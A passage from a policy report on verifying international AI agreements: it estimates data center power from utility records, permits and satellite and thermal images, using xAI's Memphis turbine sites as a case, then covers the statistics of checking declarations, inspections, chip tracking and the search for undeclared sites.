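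The utility's own figures were close to this. In May 2025 it announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW coming through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and the utility was building the third substation to supply it. The inference worked because the analysts had a neighboring substation with a known rating for comparison. Without one, a substation's area would be a much weaker guide to its capacity, because area also depends on voltage and layout.

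The 300 MW total is a capacity. If Colossus drew the usual 60 to 80% of it, the site would average 180 to 240 MW. Meter readings would show the actual average, but utilities generally keep individual customers' readings confidential.

Regional load data measure actual electricity use, but they combine many customers. A new 300 MW site would add less than 3% to New York City's peak demand, and the extra demand on a hot afternoon could easily hide that. Analysts would do better to look at demand in the middle of the night, when most other customers use less and a data center keeps running.

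Public records differ greatly between countries, as the table shows in broad terms.

| Place | Electricity records | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Hourly demand by grid region; many utility filings and statements | Often in local online databases |
| European Union | Hourly demand by country or market zone; data center reports only as totals | Emissions permits for large engines and turbines, usually online |
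| Gulf states | Mostly annual totals and project announcements | Rarely online |
| China | Monthly national totals and some provincial figures | Scarce for outsiders |

If states exchange declarations, the United States could ask for each entry to come with some of these records, since its own are already largely public.

### Air and water permits

Most data centers need an air permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit normally lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Applications can also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name, none of which an analyst can reliably get from a photograph of bare ground.

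Owners often install enough backup generators to keep the whole site running, so multiplying the number of generators by their capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's peak power. This estimate can be too high or too low. If a permit lists 50 generators of 3 MW each, or 150 MW in total, the site may need only 120 MW and have ten spares. Or it may use 300 MW and back up only half of it, perhaps because a training run can stop during a power cut and resume from a saved copy. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

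Water permits are useful mainly for sites that cool by evaporation. Removing 100 MW of heat by evaporation takes about 3,500 cubic meters of water a day, more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. A site with air-cooled chillers could release the same heat and use hardly any water, so a small water permit is not evidence of a small data center.

Some owners also install equipment that no permit covers. That happened in Memphis.

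### The turbines at Colossus

xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026, began building Colossus in spring 2024. It used gas turbines on trailers to generate electricity at the site. On March 31, 2025, a photographer flew over the site for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines. The photographs showed 35 of them, more than double the 15 that xAI had permission to operate, Data Center Dynamics reported.

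Sources differ on when 15 temporary turbines received permits. The Federation of American Scientists gives the date as 2024. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that the county did not permit them until July 2025, and that county officials maintained the turbines needed no permit. On either account, at least 20 of the turbines in the photographs had no permit.

The law center also used a thermal camera on a flight and found more than 30 turbines running. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October 19, 2025, shows 12 turbines at Colossus, within the limit of 15. Anyone with a recent, sharp image, including a rival state, could have made the same count without a plane.

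### The power plant across the state line

By then xAI was generating more power elsewhere. Its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, is just north of the Mississippi border, and its main power plant is across the border in Southaven. An analyst who searched only Tennessee's permits would have missed the plant. A site declaration should therefore include any power plant built mainly for the data center, even one outside the fence.

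In March 2025, xAI sent the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) documents about bringing 1.56 GW of turbines to its second site. The documents, which the law center obtained through a freedom of information request, gave early warning of the scale. E&E News' *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* reported that this much power would take 40 to 90 turbines.

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it would not need air permits for trailer-mounted turbines that stayed less than 12 months. The first turbines began running that summer. Outsiders would normally have learned the number of turbines from the permits, so the exemption meant they had to get it from other sources.

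| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Reports of the first turbines |
| January 2026 | 27, at least 15 of them running | Regulators' emails and thermal drone images |
| June 2026 | 57 to 59 | Court filings and the law center |
| July 2026 | 69 | State regulators |

Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, took the January images. Gillies explains in *Inside the reporting* that its reporter flew a rented thermal drone from the backyard of a resident across the street. Three experts studied the images, and emails between xAI's consultants and the regulator confirmed the total of 27. This is the best public test of thermal imaging at an AI site, but it was an easy one, because turbine exhaust is far hotter than the air from a chiller and a drone gets much closer than a satellite. A rival state could not legally fly a drone over the site without permission.

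The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026 for running the plant without air permits. Its complaint put the capacity of the 27 turbines at 495 MW or more, about 18 MW each. If the 15 running in January were of average size, they could have supplied at most about 275 MW.

By June, xAI had 57 turbines at Southaven, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Meyer (2026), the law center's litigation director, put the number at 59 in *Community health is at risk as Trump admin defends illegal xAI pollution* and noted that the Justice Department did not dispute it. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported from regulators' emails that this was about twice the number xAI had admitted.

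Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that state regulators counted 69 turbines in July, when the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW. That is about 26 MW per turbine, compared with an earlier average of 18 MW, so the newer turbines were probably larger. An analyst who multiplied the July count by the earlier average would have estimated about 1,260 MW, nearly 30% too low.

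Even the correct generating capacity would not show exactly how much power Colossus 2 uses. Epoch AI's late-2026 estimate of 946 MW of IT power implies about 1,320 MW for the facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. The plant can generate a third more than that, possibly because some turbines are spares and others are there for future growth.

The lawsuit is ongoing. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that closing the plant would threaten national security, but the court refused on October 19, 2026. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it has the power to end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP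 lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). If that ruling stands, plants like this one will need permits, which will give outsiders better records to check.

### What a site off the grid leaves behind

On-site generation can keep most or all of a data center's electricity supply out of public grid records. Companies can have commercial reasons for generating their own power, so doing so is not in itself a sign of concealment. xAI brought in turbines because the grid could not deliver enough electricity in time. Such delays can mean lost revenue, since an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to an estimate by the energy data firm Cleanview, cited by Gaffney. Natural gas accounts for about three quarters of the power that American data centers plan to generate for themselves, according to another Cleanview estimate, cited by Floodlight.

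A gas plant is hard to hide from satellites. Its turbines usually stand in rows, with round exhaust stacks and square air filters that are visible in sharp images. The plant also releases heat, mostly through its exhaust. At 40% efficiency, a plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity burns gas at a rate of 2,500 MW, and the other 1,500 MW becomes heat. The data center's computers then turn the 1,000 MW of electricity into heat as well. A site that switched from the grid to its own gas plant would therefore release two and a half times as much heat as before.

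The same plant would need more than 5 million cubic meters of gas a day, which usually requires a large pipeline. Building one leaves a long strip of cleared land, which is easy to see even in free images if it crosses forest. American interstate pipeline companies must publish the daily volumes scheduled at their delivery points. If a data center's plant has its own delivery point, an analyst could use these volumes to estimate the data center's actual power use from day to day, which grid records seldom allow. Companies whose pipelines stay within one U.S. state may not publish such detailed figures.

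Exhaust gases are harder to use as evidence. The 27 turbines in the NAACP's complaint could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and some satellites measure nitrogen dioxide. But the satellites' pixels are several kilometers wide, so near a city like Memphis it would be hard to separate a power plant's emissions from those of traffic and other industry.

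## Comparing a declaration with the evidence

A state that compares a rival's declaration with its own estimate of the same site will almost always find a difference, because no estimate is exact. It needs a procedure for deciding which differences matter. If the difference were too large to be ordinary error, the state would ask its rival for an explanation. If the explanation were unconvincing, it could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a place it suspects. Someone would then have to judge whether the declaration was false.

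Suppose a government declares a site with 500 MW of IT power, and a rival's analysts estimate 800 MW from its chillers.

### Making a fair comparison

The declared figure and the estimate from outside evidence must describe the same quantity on the same date. Abilene's IT power quadrupled between March and late 2026, so an analyst who compared a March declaration with a November image would find a large discrepancy even if the declaration was accurate. Mistaking facility power for IT power could add another 20 to 40% at the peak PUE values that Epoch AI normally assumes.

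Analysts should also settle on their estimate before they see the declared figure. Epoch AI had to choose among six figures for each building at Abilene, the highest being 190 MW. An analyst who knew that the owner had declared 190 MW could easily find reasons to prefer the highest, which would make the comparison worthless as a check.

A ratio is the best measure of the gap between the declaration and the evidence, because the errors in these estimates grow with the size of the site. Here the ratio is 800 ÷ 500, or 1.6.

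### How large a gap is suspicious

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Suppose the errors are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio between estimate and truth follows a bell curve, here centered on zero. An estimate is then as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low. The rival can use this to work out a rule in four steps.

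1. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the center. The natural logarithm of 1.4 is 0.336, so the standard deviation is 0.336 ÷ 1.28 = 0.2625, or about 0.26.
2. The rival decides to accept false alarms at 5% of honest sites. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the center, and 1.645 × 0.2625 = 0.432.
3. Converting back from logarithms, e<sup>0.432</sup> = 1.54. The rival therefore questions any estimate more than 1.54 times the declared figure, which is 770 MW for this site.
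4. To have an 80% chance of catching a false entry, the true figure must be another 0.84 standard deviations above that line. The total is 2.486 × 0.2625 = 0.653, and e<sup>0.653</sup> = 1.92. The site would need a true IT power of about 960 MW.

The estimate of 800 MW is above the line, so the rival would ask about it. But if the rival tolerated false alarms at only 1% of honest sites, the line would rise to 1.84 times the declared figure, or 920 MW, and the rival would not ask about the same estimate. The table shows how often the rival would ask under each rule.

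| True IT power of a site declared at 500 MW | Chance of a question, 5% rule | Chance of a question, 1% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 5% | 1% |
| 600 MW | 17% | 5% |
| 750 MW | 46% | 22% |
| 1,000 MW | 84% | 62% |
| 1,500 MW | 99% | 97% |

Under the stricter rule, a government could therefore leave 250 MW out of its declaration, more than Abilene's entire IT power in March, and go undetected slightly more than half the time.

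An estimate above the line is also weaker evidence of cheating than it sounds. Suppose 5 of 100 sites really have 1.92 times their declared power and the other 95 are honest. The 5% rule would flag about four of the five, along with nearly five honest sites. More than half of the flagged sites would be honest, which is a good reason to ask about a gap before accusing anyone of cheating.

The real false-alarm rate might be higher than 5%, because a bell curve doesn't account for blunders such as when Epoch AI misidentified cooling equipment at Fairwater. Epoch AI's database consists mostly of American sites, where permits and company statements help to correct the estimates, so the factor of 1.4 may be too optimistic for a country that publishes little.

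### Pooling many sites

If a government declares 20 sites, its rival can test them together by averaging the logarithms of the 20 gaps between declaration and evidence. This partly cancels errors that arise separately at each site, such as a miscounted row of fans in a blurred image or a few spare chillers at one site. If the sites are equally uncertain, averaging divides these errors by the square root of 20, or about 4.5.

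Averaging, even over a thousand sites, does not reduce errors that the estimates share, such as overestimating how much heat a common type of chiller can remove or using the wrong value for cooling overhead.

The table assumes that the government understates every site by the same factor. The last two rows also assume that half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from shared errors, a share chosen for illustration rather than measured.

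| What the rival tests | Standard deviation | Gap that leads to a question | Understatement caught 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 0.26 | 1.54 times | 1.92 times |
| 20 sites, no shared errors | 0.06 | 1.10 times | 1.16 times |
| 20 sites, half the variance shared | 0.19 | 1.37 times | 1.60 times |
| 1,000 sites, half the variance shared | 0.19 | 1.36 times | 1.59 times |

Once shared errors dominate, increasing the number of sites from 20 to 1,000 barely helps. A visit to a single site could help much more, because if inspectors checked the true capacity of one common type of chiller, analysts could correct their estimates wherever that type appeared. Shared errors account for half of the variance, and removing them entirely would lower the two thresholds for a single site to 1.36 and 1.59.

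Pooling is also poor at finding one bad entry in a long list. If 20 sites are the same size and one has twice its declared power, the declared total is only about 5% too low. That gap would not prompt the rival to ask about it, even with no shared errors across sites. The rival would also have to check each site individually. But if each check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest site and the errors are independent, checking 20 honest sites has a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

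### Asking questions and requesting a visit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suggests how a state could respond to ambiguous evidence. The state would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, and then seek more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allowed. In an extreme case, it could demand that the owner switch off some computers during the investigation. It could also impose a partial penalty when the evidence was ambiguous, so that a government could not gain much by committing many small violations that were each hard to prove.

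In the invented case, the declaring government might reply that three of every eight chillers are spares. That would explain the whole gap, and it could be true, since Google's cooling towers at Omaha have more than twice the nominal capacity that the computers there seem to need. The rival could ask for the building's electrical plans and compare thermal images from several hot days. If nearly all the chillers were running hard at once, the explanation would look doubtful.

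The next step is a challenge inspection, for which the Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-known procedure. A member can request an inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, according to the U.S. regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention*. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it, so the suspected state cannot block it alone.

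The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is weaker on this point. Challenge inspections would need approval from its executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China and make all proactive decisions by consensus. As written, either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear nonproliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, which would at least attach a consequence to a veto.

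Even a strong right to inspect may go unused. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection instead of launching airstrikes on April 14, 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. It also questions the choice of one of the targets. Governments that already trust their own intelligence may see little reason to wait for inspectors, including in a dispute over a data center.

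### What inspectors could settle

Inspectors could look directly at the chips, which satellites cannot do. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors compare each chip's identifier with the declared inventory, check that the total computing capacity is within the agreed limit, and look for signs of tampering.

Inspectors on site could check a declaration by opening a random sample of racks. Suppose a site has 1,400 racks, as Epoch AI estimates Abilene had in May 2026, and 5% of them hold newer chips than the owner declared. If inspectors opened 59 racks at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with undeclared chips. For analysts outside the site to have an 80% chance of noticing a discrepancy, the site's power would have to be nearly twice the declared figure, and a change of chips might not alter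 the power at all.

Random sampling works only if the inspectors know about every rack. An owner could put undeclared chips in a hidden room, and if those chips used 50 MW at a 500 MW site, the extra cooling would be well within the error of an outside estimate. The IAEA faces a similar problem at nuclear plants, so its inspectors compare each plant with its declared design, including during construction, when hidden rooms and pipes are easier to find. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers. Visits would have to start during construction, so an agreement would need to list sites well before they opened.

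According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, without new technology. The cameras would help show that declared chips had not left the building between visits. The IAEA already does this kind of work at nuclear facilities, where it uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, by the figures Scher and colleagues quote.

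Inspectors would find it harder to establish what the chips did last month. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, up to 108 hours can pass between an inspection team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site. A similar delay would be too short for an operator to empty a large data center discreetly, but the operator could stop a computation in seconds and run something else. Inspectors could examine activity logs, but Wasil and colleagues warn that an owner could falsify them.

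### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues focus mainly on what the chips are doing. They ask how a state could verify that another government was following rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months, even if that government was determined to cheat. The verifying state would have to establish that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that no other large-scale work took place at declared data centers, and that there were no hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues identify six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, do all of this without the other layers.

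| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Serious unsolved security problems; owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs new sensors and computers that both sides trust |
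| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Questioners look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, cameras and inspections for hidden computers as supplementary methods, not as layers in this framework. They list 15 such methods, each either too limited to complete any of the tasks or too easy to evade. A satellite image cannot show what the chips are computing, and a government could build a data center underground.

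This is a fair judgement for rules on how states use AI, but a state that declares a list of sites is claiming less. Baker and colleagues drop the checks on use when the rule is a cap on the computing capacity a state owns, and keep only the search for undeclared chips. Images are more useful for that purpose, since they at least give an upper bound on the power a visible site could use. A layer is also hard to distinguish from a supplement in practice, because an intelligence agency would study satellite images alongside everything else it had collected.

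Another reason to give satellites more weight is that the first three layers depend on technology that nobody has yet made secure against a determined government. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said that barely 50 people worldwide were working on such technology, even by some optimistic measures. If governments wanted a deal before the technology was ready, the institute expects intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking, using satellite and infrared images, human sources, intercepted communications, and records of chip sales.

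Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites also need no permission, but recommend them as a first filter that needs support from other evidence. Six of the eight proposals they compare include satellites, and seven include on-site inspectors. For an early agreement on the location and rough size of sites, satellites could reasonably be used for most routine checks, with inspectors for the doubtful cases. The alternatives are immature, but that does not make satellite images more accurate, and the images would still be a poor basis for rules on what the chips may do.

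### How much doubt to accept

A government has to judge for itself whether to tolerate false alarms at 5% of honest sites or at 1%, because arithmetic cannot settle the question. Daley gives the example of the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and no technical expert had calculated either one. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

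Opponents of a complete ban could exploit real scientific doubts. A nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, so a country might be able to hide a test that way. Opponents emphasized the conditions in which this would work best, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to do and what would happen to a country that was caught. The science alone did not establish how much risk was acceptable.

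A list of data centers would invite the same dispute. An opponent could correctly point out that a government might add 250 MW to a declared 500 MW and usually escape notice. A supporter could correctly reply that a government doing this at 20 sites should expect about nine questions instead of one. Daley also describes a possible cycle in which a state limits access because it fears spying, the limits leave more doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand access that the state fears even more.

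Daley proposes testing the methods before negotiating positions harden, with agreed assumptions about how a state might cheat, independent replication, and published ranges of uncertainty. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the 1996 test ban treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles. In one fairly simple test for data centers, each country's analysts could estimate the power of several foreign sites from outside, and the owners would then reveal the true figures. Both governments would then have an error rate they had measured together, instead of Epoch AI's factor of 1.4.

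How certain a state needs to be also depends on what the agreement is for. Daley considers a bargain in which the United States and China keep developing AI but warn each other about large training runs. He calls this weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, because surprises would do less harm. Suppose instead that a treaty capped each site at 1,000 MW, and a government declared 950 MW for a site that really had 1,300. Under the 5% rule, a rival would question that declaration only about one time in three. If the purpose was early warning, the rival would worry more about a site with three times its declared power, which it would question 99% of the time under the same rule.

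This is a good argument for starting with early warning, but it has limits. False alarms still matter, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing ahead may speed up too. Daley adds that a state which expects a durable advantage from being first has little reason to give its rival any warning. A warning that comes after a model has been trained and copied is also too late to prevent much. Satellites can reveal a new building more than a year before it opens, but they may give no warning if the owner installs better chips in an existing building.

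## Finding data centers that were not declared

All the checks described so far begin at a declared site. For an undeclared site, analysts have no address and no declared figure to compare with their own, so they have to pick it out from all the other large buildings in a country. Baker and colleagues point out that a set of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the violation others are least likely to notice. Measuring declared sites more accurately therefore achieves very little if a government can easily hide a whole site.

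### Looking for new buildings and heat

The cheapest way to search a country is change detection. Software compares two images of the same ground taken months apart and marks places where someone has cleared land or put up a large roof. Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough for this. Analysts then buy sharper images of only the marked places and look for chillers, generators and a substation.

Suppose the software finds 20,000 large new buildings in a year, ten of which are hidden data centers. Sharp images of one square kilometer around each building would cost $300,000 at the lowest commercial price, compared with more than $140 million for the whole of China. If analysts recognize 90% of the data centers and mistake 1% of the other buildings for data centers, they will flag about 209 buildings, nine of which are hidden data centers. Most of the rest would be factories and hospitals,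 but an intelligence agency could easily keep watching them all.

The method fails if nothing changes outdoors. A government that put computers into an existing factory would not clear land or build a new roof, so the factory would not be among the 20,000 buildings.

A heat survey might find a data center in a reused building, but free thermal images are too coarse to show individual chillers, and a company with a sharper sensor has to know where to point it. A national survey would also pick up many other hot sites. SatVu plans to use its thermal images to monitor blast furnaces, cement kilns and gas flares as well as data centers, according to DataCentreNews UK. Thermal images are more useful for sorting sites that analysts already suspect. For example, a supposed warehouse that stays warm all night would be worth checking further.

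### Following electricity, suppliers and people

A large data center needs a high-voltage power line or its own power plant, so analysts could trace power lines and gas pipelines and check what each large branch supplies. In the United States, a Reuters review of regulatory filings, published in The Standard, found dozens of large off-grid power projects for data centers, often approved quickly and in secrecy. One resident near Meta's 800-acre site at Bowling Green, Ohio, had not been told about a gas plant across the street before construction appeared. Those filings were public, but a closed country might publish none, and analysts would then have to find the power plants in overhead images.

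National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal an undeclared data center in a big country. Based on Epoch AI's figures for 30 GW of data centers, a 1 GW project would use less than 0.1% of China's power generation, but about 3% of Britain's. The British government could hardly hide that much in its statistics.

Baker and colleagues note that suppliers' public statements and private records could also reveal hidden sites, because data centers have many specialized components besides AI chips. If a manufacturer had sold a company enough chillers for 500 MW and the company's declared sites used only 200 MW, investigators could ask where the other chillers were. But a country that makes its own chillers and transformers can keep those records from foreigners.

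Hiring can also reveal a project, through job advertisements or experts who suddenly stop publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project, even though it employed more than 100,000 people and stayed hidden from the public until 1945.

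Baker and colleagues observe that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. These agencies' informants and hackers do not need the suspected state's cooperation. A country with a weak intelligence service might have to rely on a stronger one. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each has its own reasons to catch the other in a violation.

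### Counting chips instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so there are few places to watch. Tracking chips would also help if a government split them among many small sites that work together, because the buildings would be hard to find but the sites would still need as many chips in total as one large data center.

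The simplest version of this method subtracts the number of chips analysts have located from the number factories have made. Epoch AI publishes a comparison of this kind for its own database. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI calculates this share by dividing the capacity operating at the sites it has found by the capacity of all the chips sold. It estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* reports that the known sites had 5.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026, and that companies had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, so the share was 26%. Epoch AI left out sales from early 2026 because it assumes that a chip takes three months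 to go into use.

| Date | Sites in the database | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| March 31, 2026 | – | 26% |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 96 | 46% |

The first share in the table comes from 404 Media. The ten sites added since September raised the share by only two percentage points, partly because the world's total capacity was also growing. The giant sites were also easier to find. An earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), had more than 500 entries but covered only 10 to 20% of capacity.

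The comparison shows that Epoch AI has missed a lot of chips but gives only a vague idea of how many, so the interval matters more than the 46% for anyone looking for hidden chips. For every million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI has located, the central estimate implies that it has missed about 1.2 million, and the ends of the interval imply 0.27 million and 2.3 million.

### What Epoch AI misses, and what a state might find

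Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news, social media or other databases, all of which give the largest projects the most coverage. Its staff also prioritize large sites, especially in the United States. They acknowledge that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant share of capacity. A hundred sites of 50 MW each would have a third as much IT power as all the sites in the database combined.

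Some of the missing capacity is in data centers that opened before 2024, which Epoch AI chose to leave out, with some exceptions. Their chips still count toward world sales. Epoch AI's staff also find sites by accident, which suggests that there are more to find. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

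A hidden site's chance of discovery could be higher or lower than 46%. Epoch AI is a small group that relies on open sources, whereas a major power has its own satellites, spies and customs records, and can put far more people on the search. But most of Epoch AI's sites are in the United States, and few of their owners are trying to hide them. The same staff would probably find much less in a country that punished people for talking about data centers.

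It is also unclear how much better a state would do. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk tries to count China's chips from outside and can only hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation, which suggests that it considers their current methods inadequate.

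### How large a hidden project would be

Plan A, the proposed bargain between the United States and China, has to allow for a covert project on either side. Its scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029, or 0.25% of a world total of about 200 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at around 20 million at the end of 2025, so the scenario assumes tenfold growth in three years. The covert project would be very large by today's standards, with about half the computing capacity of Stargate Abilene.

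Its power needs depend heavily on which chips it uses. The table divides 500,000 by the computing capacity per megawatt of IT power at two real sites, and then by the capacity per megawatt forecast for new buildings there.

| Chips like those at | H100-equivalents per MW | IT power | Number of 100 MW sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Omaha site today | 840 | about 600 MW | 6 |
| Huawei's Horinger site today | 480 | about 1,050 MW | 10 or 11 |
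| Omaha's fifth building, forecast for July 2028 | 5,080 | about 100 MW | 1 |
| Horinger's next new building, forecast for February 2028 | about 270 | about 1,800 MW | 18 |

With today's chips, the project would need 600 to 1,050 MW of IT power, or 840 to 1,470 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI puts the cost of land, buildings and utility works at about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power. These alone would therefore cost $7 billion to $13 billion at mostly American prices, before any spending on secrecy.

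Under the forecasts for 2028, a government with Google's newest chips could fit the whole project into a single 100 MW site. A government that depended on Huawei's chips might need far more power than it would today, because Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building to have less computing capacity per megawatt than the existing ones. The origin of the hidden chips could therefore matter as much as their number, and chips bought abroad would be the most worrying.

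A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, and it assumes that both governments are competent and that China starts a year before the deal. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. At Horinger's current ratio of power to computing capacity, the low end would need about 420 MW and the high end about 5,800 MW, which would be much harder to conceal.

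Subtracting located chips from total sales could not reveal a project that used 0.25% of all chips sold. If the estimate of total sales were off by 5%, the error would be 10 million H100-equivalents, twenty times the size of the project.

Tracking individual chips could work much better. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples of chips, from the factory until their destruction. If 0.25% of the recorded chips were missing and inspectors asked to see 1,200 at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of those 1,200 was missing.

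The owner might reply that the chip had broken and been scrapped. If owners wrote off 1% of the 200 million chips in a year, those 2 million write-offs would be enough to hide the chips for four such projects. Inspectors would therefore have to certify that broken chips had been destroyed, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires. The sample would also miss any chip that was never recorded, which is most likely for chips sold before the agreement. Baker and colleagues think investigators could trace many of these afterwards, though with difficulty.

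### Whether it could stay secret

People who doubt that a government could hide a project this size point to the number of workers it needs and the heat it gives off. Stargate Abilene needed a few thousand construction workers and about two years, according to Epoch AI. Developing a leading model also takes many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these counts probably leave out most of the staff who ran the data centers.

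Suppose everyone who understands a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of revealing it to a foreign government, independently of the others. With 3,000 such people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 95%. With 300, it is 26%. If careful vetting cuts each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the figures fall to 26% and 3%. A large, ordinary workforce would therefore probably leak the project within a year, but a small, carefully chosen one probably would not. The number of people who understand a project may be small, since many builders might not know what the building was for, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

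The heat is harder to avoid, because even underground computers must release their 600 MW or more of it somewhere. Hiding a site can also involve more people. Baker and colleagues say that an underwater data center, for example, might require help from one of the few companies that have built one. They expect that building underground or disguising the site as another kind of facility would also raise costs and involve more accomplices.

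Those who think a government could hide a data center reply that it would not have to build an obvious one. A large factory may already have a suitable power supply and be expected to give off heat. At a military base, guards and unexplained construction are normal. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* applies this argument to a high-security complex in southwest Beijing that covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon. Citing the Financial Times, it notes signs of underground construction. The complex would have room for a data center, but that is not evidence that it contains one. The same reasoning would cast suspicion on almost any large military base.

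Secrecy about a location is not good evidence of a hidden military project. Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center buildout being done in secret location* reports that a former cryptocurrency mining company will not disclose where in the United States it is building a 430 MW AI data center, because it wants to avoid a backlash from local residents.

Iran secretly began building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, but the American, British and French governments found out and exposed it in September 2009, before it opened. An enrichment plant of that size uses far less electricity than a 100 MW data center, so a data center that large should be easier to find. But the secret nuclear sites we know about are mostly ones that somebody discovered, and nobody can say how many others have escaped notice.

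The two sides disagree less if they specify the size of the project. A major intelligence agency would probably notice a gigawatt of new construction, with new power lines and thousands of workers, within two years. It might miss a single 100 MW hall in an old industrial building for that long, especially if the hall's chips had left the official records before the agreement began. Whether a hall that size would be enough to matter is a separate dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Plan A team calculates that a government with a hidden 1.5% of the world's capacity would need more than ten years to develop AI that gave it a decisive advantage. It could take far less time if the secret project found or stole better algorithms.

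A state that suspected a military complex of hiding a data center would eventually want to send inspectors. START's suspect-site inspections would not have helped, because they covered only places on an agreed list. Few governments would let foreigners move freely around a command center, but they might more readily accept managed access, in which the host can shield secrets while inspectors answer an agreed question. For example, inspectors could check how much electricity enters the complex and where its heat comes out, without seeing the rooms where officers work.

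## China's planned computing hubs seen from outside

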